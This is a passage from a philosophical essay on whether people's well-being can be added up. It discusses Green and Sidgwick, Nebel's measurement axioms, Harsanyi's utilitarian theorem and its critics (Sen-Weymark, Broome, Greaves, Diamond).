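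The exchange rate does not fit either description. Driving on the left serves people as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same, but a rate of 1.33 serves Eve worse than 1.67 because it leaves her with the dishes. Couples may well settle the rate by habit, as Narens and Skyrms suppose. In the book, as Browning and Veit quote it, comparisons that rest on such a convention have "a moral status rather than a factual one". If so, Eve can ask for a moral reason for the rate. Telling her that she gave way twice as fast as Adam, or that they might have agreed on something else, does not give her one.

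## Is there such a thing as a sum of well-being?

Suppose Adam and Eve find a good moral reason for their exchange rate, and everybody else adopts it. Each person's well-being now has a number on a common scale, and we can add these numbers. But being able to add numbers doesn't make their sum an amount of something. We can add up the house numbers in a street, for example, and the sum isn't an amount of anything. In this section, all the numbers represent well-being, and we assume that different people's levels are comparable.

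### Nobody enjoys the total

The best-known statement of the doubt comes from T. H. Green's *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883): "A sum of pleasures is not a pleasure." Green opposed hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. He attacked two beliefs that hedonists often held together, that people desire nothing except pleasure and that they most desire the greatest sum of pleasures. Green reasoned that to desire a pleasure is to imagine a feeling and want to have it. But each pleasant feeling ends before the next begins, so nobody can feel the sum or imagine feeling it. If people desire only feelings, they cannot desire a sum of them.

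Green did not deny that somebody might want a long series of pleasures. But he thought this person must also have a different kind of desire, to satisfy a self that outlasts each pleasure. He doubted that a series could satisfy that desire, because only one pleasure is present at a time and none is left at the end.

Henry Sidgwick defended the sum in *The Methods of Ethics*. In an earlier work, Green had claimed that pleasant feelings are not quantities we can add, apparently because they come one after another. Sidgwick replied that hours also come one after another, and we add them. In the *Prolegomena*, Green allowed that we can add pleasures in thought, though not in enjoyment. Sidgwick thought this conceded everything a hedonist needs. No hedonist expected to enjoy a lifetime's happiness all at once, and the total can guide our choices as long as our actions can raise or lower it. One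 can also defend the sum without being a hedonist, as Hastings Rashdall did in an 1899 article, *Can There Be a Sum of Pleasures?*

Sidgwick was right that things can add up without existing at the same time, as hours do. But hours are lengths of time. Points in time also come one after another, yet their sum has no meaning. If you wake at seven and have coffee at eight, adding the two times gives fifteen, which doesn't measure anything about your morning. We can add any numbers in thought, so being able to add them doesn't show that the total is meaningful. A hedonist still has to show that pleasures add up as lengths of time do.

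C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, applied Green's point to different people. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, we may say that the room contains 2*x* of pain, but nobody in it suffers 2*x*. Lewis concluded that there can never be more suffering in the universe than one person can suffer, and that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain.

Lewis was right that two moderate toothaches do not make a severe one, but it does not follow that they involve no more pain than one. When two people each wait an hour for a bus, they lose two hours between them, though neither has waited for two hours. Lewis's argument would also apply to a single sufferer. Someone with a week-long toothache never feels more than the present moment's pain, so by the same reasoning the week would contain no more pain than its worst minute. Lewis could reply that one person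 lives through the whole week, while nobody has both toothaches. The philosopher John Taurek later used a similar thought to argue against adding up different people's losses. But the person with the week-long toothache never feels the whole week's pain at once either, so the total is not something anyone feels, even when all the pain belongs to one person.

The bus example works because we know what it means to join two hours together, but we still need to know what it would mean to join two people's pain or happiness.

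### What addition represents

In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel looks for a way of combining things that would give meaning to a sum of well-being. The mass of an object made of two separate parts is the sum of the parts' masses. But there seems to be no such thing as the beauty of Michelangelo's *David* plus the beauty of a pasta figurine, even though we can compare their beauty.

Being able to compare people's well-being numerically does not show that it can be added. Two systems at 2 °C have comparable temperatures but no combined temperature of 4 °C. The philosopher John Broome held that the total of people's numbers does measure the total of their good, because a change of scale that treats everyone alike never alters which outcome has the higher total, as long as the same people exist in every outcome. Nebel replies that a ranking can survive changes of scale even if the quantity it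 seems to measure does not exist. Ranking people by the logarithm of their height gives the same result in inches as in metres, but only because the ranking represents the order of their heights. There is no such quantity as the logarithm of a person's height. Similarly, Nebel argues, Broome's ranking stays the same because it represents the sum of people's gains and losses between outcomes.

To get a sum of well-being, we also need a real zero. Philosophers and economists have proposed several:

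- the level of a life that makes the world neither better nor worse by existing
- the level of a life that never gets better or worse as it goes on
- the level that all lives approach as they get shorter and shorter
- the value, for a person, of never existing at all
- the level of the worst life in the outcomes we are comparing

The possible zero points for well-being may not coincide. For example, a life might be good for the person who lives it even though adding that life does not make the world better. Someone who picks one of these zero points has to explain why a life at that level contains no well-being.

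Measurement theorists solve both problems for length with a single set of conditions. We write *a* ≽ *b* if rod *a* is at least as long as rod *b*, *a* ≻ *b* if it is longer, and *a* ∼ *b* if they are equally long. We write *a* ○ *b* for the rod we get by laying *a* and *b* end to end, and *na* for *n* copies of *a* laid end to end. The rods form an *extensive structure* if they meet five axioms:

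| Axiom | In symbols | With rods |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c* | If one rod is at least as long as another, and that one is at least as long as a third, so is the first |
| Completeness | *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a* | We can compare any two rods |
| Weak associativity | *a* ○ (*b* ○ *c*) ∼ (*a* ○ *b*) ○ *c* | With three rods in a row, it doesn't matter which join we make first |
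| Independence | *a* ≽ *b* exactly when *a* ○ *c* ≽ *b* ○ *c*, and exactly when *c* ○ *a* ≽ *c* ○ *b* | Adding the same rod to both, at either end, never changes which is longer |
| Archimedean | If *a* ≻ *b*, then for any *c* and *d* there is a number *n* such that *na* ○ *c* ≽ *nb* ○ *d* | Enough copies of a small advantage make up for any head start |

To illustrate the Archimedean axiom, suppose *a* is 11 cm long, *b* is 10 cm, *c* is 1 cm and *d* is 100 cm. One side consists of *c* plus copies of *a*, and the other consists of *d* plus the same number of copies of *b*. The first side starts 99 cm shorter but gains 1 cm on the second each time a copy is added to both, so with 99 copies both sides are 1,090 cm long. If *d* were infinitely longer than *c*, no number of copies would make the first side as long as the second.

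When all five axioms hold, and only then, we can give each rod a number *u* so that longer rods get higher numbers and

*u*(*a* ○ *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*).

The result is a ratio scale, so only the unit is arbitrary; the structure fixes the zero. If joining *b* to any *a* leaves the result as long as *a*, *u*(*b*) must be 0. An item that makes things worse when joined to others gets a negative number, which never happens with rods but could with lives.

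The way of joining must also be natural. We could define "joining" two bodies warmer than the freezing point of water as picking out a third whose Celsius temperature is the sum of theirs. With enough bodies, this definition would satisfy all the axioms, but we would not have combined anything. Nebel leaves "natural" vague and tests four ways of joining the things that are good or bad for people.

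### Stretches of a life

Skyrms and Narens measured one person's pleasure by joining episodes end to end. We can extend their method to everything that makes a life good. We cut all possible lives into stretches, rank the stretches by how good they are for the person who lives them, and join them by imagining one followed by another. Nobody could live the last moments of Joan of Arc and then part of somebody else's childhood, but we can replace these with equally good stretches that fit into a single life. The sum of Ann's and Bob's well-being is then the value of a long life that starts with a stretch as good as Ann's whole life and continues with one as good as Bob's.

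Transitivity and completeness are disputed for reasons that have little to do with addition. Some philosophers deny that "better than" is transitive, and many think some goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither of two goods is better and they are not equally good. Nebel accepts both axioms, and notes that if completeness fails, we might still measure well-being with lists of numbers instead of single numbers.

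Independence is harder to accept. Suppose Ann spends ten years training to be an astronaut and then becomes one. In another possible life, she spends those ten years on something equally good in itself and then becomes an astronaut without having worked for it. Many people would say the life with the training is better, because her success completes what she worked toward. If so, adding the same later period to two equally good ten-year periods produces lives of different value, which violates independence.

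The axioms also make the order of stretches irrelevant, since *u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*) equals *u*(*b*) + *u*(*a*). A life that starts badly and ends well would be exactly as good as one with the same stretches in reverse order. Anyone who values learning from mistakes, or who cares especially about a life's best moment or its ending, has to reject this.

A hedonist can answer as Skyrms and Narens answered the diner who wants dessert last. Success feels better after years of work, so the later stretch is not the same in both lives. If we insist that it feels the same, perhaps because Ann falsely remembers the training, the hedonist will say that the two lives are equally good. This position is consistent, but it requires believing that the value of a stretch depends entirely on how it feels and how long it lasts.

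Even that person has to accept an awkward consequence of the Archimedean axiom. Suppose a wonderful life lasts 100 years and each year is worth 10 units, for a total of 1,000. Suppose also that each year of a dull life is barely worth living, at 0.01 units. If the dull life lasts 100,000 years, it is as good as the wonderful one, and if it lasts longer, it is better. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart described a case like this in 1927, which is a one-person version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

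Giving up the Archimedean axiom does not help much if we keep independence. Without the axiom, we could use lists of numbers, where a higher first number wins whatever the later ones are. But suppose the wonderful life divides into equally good minutes. If one of these minutes were no better than some very long dull stretch, we could replace every minute with such a stretch and get a dull life at least as good as the wonderful one. To avoid this, each wonderful minute has to be better than any length of dull life, which Nebel finds implausible. Someone who thinks a life is good as a whole can deny that its minutes have separate values of this kind, but then has no use for a method that builds the value of a life out of its parts.

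It is also odd to make the sum across people depend on how value adds up within a life. Someone could think that the value of Ann's life is more than the sum of the values of its periods and still think that Ann and Bob together have twice as much well-being as Ann alone.

### Lives side by side

The simplest way to combine whole lives is to put the people who live them into one population. If two populations we combine share a life, we replace it in one of them with an equally good life. Two equally good lives seem to contain twice as much well-being as one, but we have to say which property of the population is supposed to double.

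One candidate property is how good the population is. A life would then have zero well-being if adding it to any population made that population neither better nor worse. The axioms hold for this property only if *totalism* is true, meaning that one population is better than another exactly when it has a greater sum of well-being.

Egalitarians reject independence here. An egalitarian might, for example, judge a population by its total well-being minus the gap between the best-off and worst-off person.

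| Levels of well-being | Total | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4, 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 5, 5, 8 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 4, 8, 8 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

This egalitarian ranks a pair of people with well-being of 5 and 5 above a pair with 4 and 8, but adding a person at 8 to each pair reverses the ranking. She cares about total well-being as well as equality, so she needs an account of what the total is. She cannot get it from the goodness of populations, because on her view that goodness is not additive.

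Anyone who accepts the axioms here is committed to the Repugnant Conclusion in its usual form. Suppose ten billion people each live at level 100, for a total of a trillion. A population whose members all have lives at level 1, barely worth living, is better if it has more than a trillion members. Some totalists accept this. Parfit did not, although he thought the larger population might well contain the greater sum of well-being. He therefore needed a sum that does not depend on which population is better.

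We could instead consider how good things are for the people in each population. Suppose one population has ten people at well-being level 8 and another has a hundred people at level 1. The larger population has the higher total, 100 compared with 80. But each of the ten is much better off than any of the hundred, so the lives in the smaller population seem better for the people who live them. Adding more people at level 1 does not seem to change that. Goodness for people therefore does not grow with the number of people in the way the axioms require.

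The difficulty is that well-being is always somebody's, and a population is not one more person for whom things can go well.

### One person living every life

We can give the sum of well-being an owner by imagining one person who lives the lives in turn, without remembering earlier ones or expecting later ones. This person might live Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's. In the toothache example, the same person would suffer both toothaches. The sum of well-being in a world would then be the value, for this person, of living every life in it. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed a similar test in 1946, asking which of two sets of experiences you would prefer if you had to live all the lives yourself.

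It also allows the shape of a single life to matter, because we never cut a life into stretches. But it works only if a person can survive into another life. If surviving requires memories or some other psychological connection, whoever lives Napoleon's life is not you. If you are essentially a particular human organism, you cannot have two lives either. It would be strange if we had to settle the nature of personal identity before we could say that two happy people have more well-being than one.

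Independence is a problem here too. The axioms imply that if your life is good, living it twice is better than living it once, and living it a thousand times is better still. But you could reasonably think your life is good without wanting to repeat it. You might at least prefer a series of different, equally good lives to repeating the same one, and independence rules out that preference.

The order of the lives can matter too. Nebel imagines someone who spends one life working for justice and then returns as a despicable person who destroys everything the first life achieved. That seems worse than first causing great injustice and then spending a life making up for it, even if the separate lives are equally good in both cases. People who care only about how each life feels will not find this persuasive, particularly if nobody remembers their previous life.

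All the methods so far also assume that a life has the same value whatever happens outside it. Many people think it can be bad for you if your descendants slander you, or good for you if others complete a project you contributed to. Love and friendship also depend on other people's lives. On these views, moving Ann's life to a different place in the series may change its value.

### Joining facts about what is good for someone

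Nebel's last method avoids most of these objections by joining propositions, which are what "that"-clauses express, such as *that Ann is happy*. Some propositions are good or bad for a person in the most basic way. The proposition *that Ann is happy and there are at least seven giraffes* isn't one of them, because it is good for Ann only because it is good for her that she is happy. We join two basic propositions with "and", then ask how good it is for the person that both are true.

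We cannot add up well-being simply by joining statements with "and", because "Ann is happy and Ann is happy" describes nothing better for Ann than "Ann is happy" does. The value of a whole can also differ from the sum of the values of its parts. The philosopher G. E. Moore called such wholes *organic unities* in 1903. For example, taking pleasure in an excellent activity may be worth more than the value of the pleasure plus the value of the activity.

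Moore still held that we should add the value of the parts, along with any value that comes from combining them. Suppose Ann's happy childhood is worth 10 to her and her sad adulthood −6. If it's also bad for her that her life goes downhill, and this is worth −3, the total is 1. Addition seems to fail here only if we leave out the −3.

To use this idea for measurement, we need propositions that add no new good or bad when joined. Nebel follows the philosopher Sven Danielsson in calling two propositions *evaluatively independent* if every basic good or bad that follows from both together follows from exactly one of them. In Ann's case, we replace the childhood, the adulthood and the decline with three unrelated propositions, each as good or bad for her as the one it replaces. The value of the original combination is the value of the three replacements together.

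The same procedure works across people. Suppose something is good for Ann and something else is good for Bob. We find a third person, Chloe, and two evaluatively independent propositions about her. One is as good for Chloe as the first thing is for Ann, and the other is as good for Chloe as the second is for Bob. The sum of the two benefits is how good it would be for Chloe if both propositions were true.

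Independence is now plausible, because it would fail only if joining the same proposition to two others reversed their ranking without creating any new good or bad, and it's hard to see what could explain that. The shape of a life is no longer a problem, because we can list it as a separate good. A person's well-being can also depend on things outside their life. But the method still relies on the Archimedean axiom, so someone who thinks that no number of small comforts could be as good for Chloe as a lasting friendship will reject it.

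It also relies on the very strong assumption that, however many people we include, there must be one person for whom equally good and unrelated replacements could all be true together. To add up the well-being of everyone on Earth, we would need a possible Chloe with as many separate goods and bads as eight billion people have. If the best things in life are organic unities, such as the way a person's projects and relationships fit together, we may not be able to find unrelated replacements.

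The method also depends on how specific the basic propositions are. At one extreme, only complete descriptions of the world are good or bad for Ann in the basic way, and we cannot join any of these because no two can both be true. If the basic propositions are very general, infinitely many of them might be true of a single person, and the method only covers finite lists. The method suits someone who thinks that a good life consists of a limited number of fairly separate goods, such as particular pleasures, achievements and pieces of knowledge, but not someone who thinks we can only judge a life as a whole.

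### Taking amounts as basic

A defender of the sum may think this search was unnecessary. Perhaps populations simply contain amounts of well-being, and the amount in two separate populations together is the sum of the amounts in each. We would then be measuring how much well-being there is, without claiming that more of it makes a population better. Both an egalitarian and Parfit could accept this.

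Nebel allows that this may be as deep as an explanation can go for someone who is already sure that the sum exists. But the explanation takes for granted much of what we wanted to establish. We could similarly say that a set of objects contains an amount of beauty, which grows as we add beautiful objects, but it's unclear that there is any such amount beyond how beautiful each object is. And a pile of feathers doesn't contain more density than an anvil, however big the pile is.

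Krister Bykvist has suggested joining degrees of well-being directly, instead of joining the lives or propositions that have them, just as we can speak of adding 2 kg to 3 kg without mentioning any objects. Nebel answers that he has no independent grasp of what joining two degrees of well-being would be. With mass, we understand the operation through what happens when we put objects together. To understand it in the same way for well-being, we would again need a way of joining lives or propositions. If we had one, we could use it to define the sum of two degrees, so we would not need to take that sum as basic.

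The defender can treat amounts as basic, since every theory has to leave something unexplained, but still needs a reason to think that well-being adds up as mass does and density doesn't. The way we talk doesn't provide one, since "there is more happiness in this room" sounds no more natural than "there is more beauty in this room". A hedonist has a better answer, because minutes of a pleasant feeling clearly add up, at least when the feeling is equally pleasant throughout. But this answer relies again on the method of joining stretches of time, and on everything that method assumes about what makes a life good.

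### What depends on the answer

Nebel is undecided about whether well-being has a sum and whether ethics needs one. He thinks it would be premature to conclude that the sum does not exist, since he has not tried every way of joining well-being and some people will happily accept the commitments he finds doubtful. He claims that philosophers cannot take the sum for granted, because its existence depends on what is actually good for people.

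The answer matters most when the size of the population varies. Suppose that well-being has only an interval scale, with the same unit and zero for everyone. Imagine a world in which everyone is in torment at level −100, and we could add one more person at −99. An interval scale lets us add 200 to every number, so we can also describe this case as a world at level 100 with a new person at 101. If, as in Sen's framework, a moral rule must give the same verdict whichever permitted numbers we use, it must judge the addition the same way under both descriptions.

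The rule treats a slightly milder torment the same as a slightly greater bliss, because the numbers no longer indicate whether a life is one of torment or bliss. Given a few modest further assumptions, it implies that adding a person makes a world better if their well-being is above the average and worse if it is below. Creating another person in slightly milder torment would therefore make the first world better, which Nebel finds unacceptable.

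One solution is to find a ratio scale, whose zero would separate the tormented world from the blissful one. Measurement theorists usually construct such scales by the method we used for rods. If that method fails for well-being, we have more reason to drop the requirement that a rule give the same verdict whichever permitted numbers we use. We would then be freer to choose between moral theories, but would lose a way of ruling some of them out.

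It seems easier to make the rule depend on a level that matters morally, such as the level at which a life is just worth living, without claiming that this level is zero well-being. But if we may pick one special level, we could also pick another. Setting the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100 fixes the whole Celsius scale, and setting two levels of well-being would fix that scale too. The requirement that verdicts stay the same when we change the scale would then rule out nothing. To justify using only one special level, we would have to show that it matters and that no other level does, and Nebel is not optimistic that anyone can.

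## Can utilitarians justify adding without assuming a sum?

Utilitarians would have less need to show that well-being has a sum if they could derive addition from principles that don't mention totals. Bentham told legislators to add up pleasures and pains, but Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, finds no attempt by Bentham to explain why adding is the right way to combine them. Harsanyi gave an explanation in two papers in the 1950s. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe him as going against the trend, since welfare economists at the time were still trying to do without a sum.

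In this section, *utility* always means a number derived from gambles and representing how good something is for a person. *Well-being* is a separate term, because the main dispute is whether the two are the same quantity.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, wrote about preferences between prospects. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate the argument in terms of which prospects are better. It has three premises:

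- What is good for each person obeys expected utility theory.
- What is good overall obeys expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is the Pareto criterion applied before anyone knows how things will turn out, so economists call it *ex ante Pareto*. These premises imply that we can measure overall good by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

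Expected utility theory has four axioms. We already used two of them, completeness and transitivity, for rods. *Independence* means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of some third prospect doesn't change which is better. *Continuity* means that if a banana is better than an apple and an apple is better than a coconut, then some gamble between a banana and a coconut is better than the apple, and another such gamble is worse. Someone who thinks a small gain is never worth any risk of torture, however tiny, has to reject continuity.

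Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain with fruit why the result has to be a sum. Suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. An apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. On the scale of overall good, we give two bananas a value of 1 and two coconuts a value of 0. We want to know the overall value, *x*, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Consider two ways of letting a coin decide:

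| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Prospect 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both prospects, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The prospects are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. By expected utility theory, each prospect is worth the average of its two outcomes' values. The first is worth half of *x*, since two coconuts are worth nothing. The second is worth half the sum of the value of giving only Ann her fruit and the value of giving only Bob his. Therefore *x* equals that sum.

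We still have to connect these two values to Ann's and Bob's utilities. For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana. As long as Bob has a coconut either way, ex ante Pareto makes the overall ranking follow what is good for Ann. So an apple for Ann is worth 0.6 times as much overall as a banana for Ann. If a banana for Ann alone is worth 0.4 overall and a banana for Bob alone is worth 0.6, then

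*x* = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.54.

The weights are 0.4 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob. The addition comes from averaging over the two outcomes of a coin toss, and ex ante Pareto extends it to people. We never assumed that one person's good adds to another's.

An egalitarian can object to treating the two prospects as equally good. Suppose the apple and the strawberry are bananas too. The first prospect then always leaves Ann and Bob equal, and the second always leaves one with a banana and the other with a coconut. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself knows before the coin lands that the second prospect will turn out worse in that respect. Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi answered that morality should not serve the interests of a "superindividual state", so a prospect that is worse for nobody isn't worse. But the egalitarian can agree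 that each person's chances are the same and still object that one of them is certain to end up worse off than the other.

The other premises are less critical than they look. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove aggregation theorems that don't need all of expected utility theory. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive expected utility for society from two weak dominance principles, one over risky states and one over people. And according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to a nearly linear rule. That last result doesn't help against the egalitarian, whose violations of the principle may be large.

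### Where equal weights come from

Any positive weights satisfy the theorem. Since Bob's unit of utility is arbitrary, we can multiply his numbers by his weight and write the formula as a plain sum, but this doesn't change how much he counts. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a principle of impartiality, which says that an outcome stays exactly as good if people trade levels of well-being and nothing else changes. So an outcome with Ann at level 8 and Bob at level 5 is as good as one with the levels reversed. Since overall good is a sum of utilities, the rise from 5 to 8 must add as much utility for Bob as for Ann. The same is true of every other pair of levels, so one utility function works for everyone. The principle requires us to compare levels of well-being between people, but not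 amounts.

It also requires risk to affect everybody's good in the same way. Suppose Ann's utility equals her well-being, while Bob's is the square root of his, multiplied by a weight *k*. If Ann and Bob can swap well-being levels of 9 and 1 without changing the total, then 9 + *k* = 1 + 3*k*, so *k* is 4. If they can do the same with levels of 4 and 1, then 4 + *k* = 1 + 2*k*, so *k* is 3. So no single weight is impartial in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find it incredible that everyone should have the same attitude to risk. A utilitarian can reply that what is good for Bob under risk doesn't depend on how cautious he is, but then ex ante Pareto no longer means deferring to people's own preferences.

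Harsanyi also argued for equal weights in another way. He argued that a rational observer with an equal chance of being anyone would rank outcomes by the average of everybody's utilities. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he held that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates". But the equal chance is itself an ethical postulate, since an observer twice as likely to be Ann would give her twice the weight. The observer also has to rely on extended preferences, which have the problems we have already seen.

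In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) fix the weights without comparing people's well-being. They start from Harsanyi's theorem, require that it make no difference who has which preferences, and weaken one or the other of two assumptions behind Arrow's theorem. Both versions lead to the familiar rule of scaling each person's utility from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, but they differ in which options they count.

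Someone has to choose which possible outcomes set each person's 0-to-1 scale, and an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce shows that this choice can determine which policy wins. Policy *x* gives four children 1,001 toys each and lets a fifth child die. Policy *y* saves the fifth child, but the others get only 1,000 toys each. If the scales cover only these two policies, the extra toy moves each of the four from 0 to 1, and *x* wins by 4 to 1. Suppose the scales also cover outcomes that are possible but not on offer, in which one of the other four dies. The extra toy might then be worth only 0.001 on each child's scale, so *y* scores nearly 5 and *x* still scores 4.

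Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts his premises must act as if they compared people's utilities, much as a rational gambler must act as if they assigned each horse a probability of winning. That may be true, but different sets of weights correspond to different comparisons, and the premises give no reason to prefer one set over another.

### A sum of what?

Suppose we grant the premises and equal weights, and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. The table compares three outcomes for Ann and Bob.

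| Ann's and Bob's well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The first two outcomes are equally good, although one contains 10 units of well-being and the other 8. The second is better than the third, although it contains less well-being. This ranking satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and the principle of impartiality, but gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. The theorem therefore supports adding utilities without supporting the claim that more well-being is better. Philosophers call this the Sen-Weymark objection, after Sen and the economist John Weymark.

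Well-being and its square root rank outcomes in the same order, so they differ only in how they rank gambles. With square-root utility, an even chance of level 9 or level 1 is exactly as good for Ann as level 4 for certain, although the gamble averages 5. She should be willing to give up one unit of expected well-being to avoid the risk. By the theorem, this attitude to risk implies a matching attitude to inequality, so one person at 9 and another at 1 is exactly as good as two people at 4. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this link is important whatever we decide about utilitarianism. Someone who accepts the premises cannot be cautious about risks to one person's well-being and also indifferent to how well-being is distributed between people.

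As Karni and Weymark (2024) put the objection, nonlinear transformations of a person's utilities represent the same preferences equally well, and if we use those instead, the social ranking is no longer a weighted sum. Sen agreed that utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw "no obligation" to use them whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi answered that this would mean ranking policies by the sum of people's utilities while refusing to call the utilities welfare, which he described as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He was right that the change of name doesn't affect the ranking of policies. But his premises don't imply Bentham's claim that an act is better when it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, which is stronger than the claim that some set of numbers adds up.

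The most direct way to close the gap is to argue that prospects are good for a person exactly in proportion to the well-being they can expect. The philosopher John Broome calls this *Bernoulli's hypothesis*. If it is true, utility rises in a straight line with well-being, and adding one amounts to adding the other. But it also implies that a coin toss between level 20 and level 0 is just as good for someone as staying at level 10. Broome admits that this seems implausible at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending it indirectly. If impartiality forces everyone to share one attitude to risk, they argue, neutrality stands out because it is midway between caution and recklessness. That is a reason to prefer neutrality if we have nothing else to go on, but most people already think that losing everything matters more than doubling what they have.

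### Letting gambles define the amounts

Broome replies that we may have no clear idea of an amount of well-being until we look at gambles. We can often tell which of two things is better for Ann, but he doubts that we intuitively grasp how much better it is. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for Ann as an apple, we can say that the difference in well-being between the coconut and the apple equals the difference between the apple and the banana. It is like finding that a banana and a coconut balance two identical apples on a pair of scales.

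On this view, utility measures well-being by definition. The levels we called 9, 4 and 1 are really 3, 2 and 1, and the two outcomes that tied have the same total of 4. The Sen-Weymark objection no longer applies, but utilitarians can no longer recommend a gamble because it offers more well-being on average, since "more on average" now just means that the gamble is better. A critic who ranks outcomes by the sum of square roots, in order to favour the worse off, also counts as a utilitarian, even though their rankings are the same as before.

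The definition can also conflict with other measures. Suppose Ann finds four hours of a pleasant feeling exactly as good as an even chance of nine hours or one. By Broome's definition, the three extra hours between one and four are worth as much to her as the five extra hours between four and nine. A hedonist who thinks that every equally pleasant hour contains the same amount of pleasure can't accept this.

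Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several alternatives to gambles, most of which also assume that something adds up. Comparing lengths of time, as with the beefsteak and the beer, assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its parts. We could ask how many people's minor benefits equal one person's major benefit, but this assumes the utilitarian sum. Or we could rank exchanges directly. If exchanging a neutral life for a decent one is exactly as good for Ann as exchanging the decent life for an excellent one, the decent life is halfway between the other two. This method puts no substantive restrictions on what makes a life good. If Ann can make such judgements without thinking about gambles, she has the independent idea of amounts that Broome doubts, and those amounts might not match her utility.

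Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that earlier utilitarians had an idea of amounts of well-being, but an indeterminate one. Someone moving cubic packages might ask whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone knows which packages are bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, on her view, people who spoke of quantities of well-being before the 1940s had not settled whether those quantities had to match people's utilities. Whether utility really measures well-being is then a question about words, and Harsanyi was entitled to choose a precise meaning that fits the old usage.

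She also gives a reason for choosing his. Numbers based on gambles come from judgements about what is better for a person, so they reflect how much a difference matters. If we counted the brain states between two levels of happiness instead, we might find many states between levels that hardly differ in importance.

The utilitarian gives up less by accepting Greaves's reply than Broome's, because hers makes an old idea precise instead of introducing a new one. But if she is right, Bentham's principle was at best neither true nor false. Harsanyi's premises support it on one way of making it precise, but could refute it on another, such as measuring pleasure in equally pleasant hours. The reply also fails if some measure of well-being was already the right one, as someone who accepts the formula of Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin may believe. And choosing a meaning for "well-being" doesn't show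 whether we ought to prefer 4 and 4 to 9 and 0, just as the movers can't widen a doorway by deciding what "twice as big" means.

Economists are still looking for the independent measure that Greaves thinks is missing. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) add formal conditions to defend the relevance of Harsanyi's theorem to utilitarianism against Sen. Greaves had objected that this strategy introduces a symbol for "true" well-being without showing that the symbol stands for anything. Dietrich (2025) proposes a measure of welfare on which utility combines how well off people are with how they feel about risks to their welfare. With this measure, the theorem supports giving priority to the worse off. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi could reach a sum of welfare only by assuming that society is neutral about such risks even when its members aren't. Dietrich would have society adopt its members' average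 attitude instead. If this measure captures what we mean by welfare, Sen's question was substantive and not merely verbal.

### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to overall good. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either person produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin produces an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so by Harsanyi's theorem all three options are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better than giving the medicine to Ann because it gives Bob a fair chance. If so, a mixture of two equally good outcomes can be better than either, which violates independence.

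Some utilitarians reply that tossing a coin is useful for other reasons, such as preventing favouritism and making the loser less resentful. That explains why a hospital might toss a coin, but the toss still seems fairer in an imagined case where nobody would be biased or resentful.

Another reply concerns what happens after the coin lands. If it comes up heads, the doctor can give Ann the medicine or toss again, which looks like the original choice. A doctor who always prefers tossing will never treat anybody. Diamond's defenders can say that the two situations differ because Bob has now had his chance.

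But if it matters whether Bob had a chance, we can include that in the description of the outcome. Suppose being passed over without a chance makes Bob worse off by 0.1. Giving Ann the medicine outright is then worth 0.9 and tossing the coin is worth 1, so expected utility theory ranks the toss higher, as Diamond does. This creates a problem for Harsanyi's proof, which, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, combines people's outcomes freely and gives them any probabilities. "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss" can't be the certain result of a choice that involves no toss. The more of a prospect's history we include in its outcomes, the fewer of the proof's combinations are possible.

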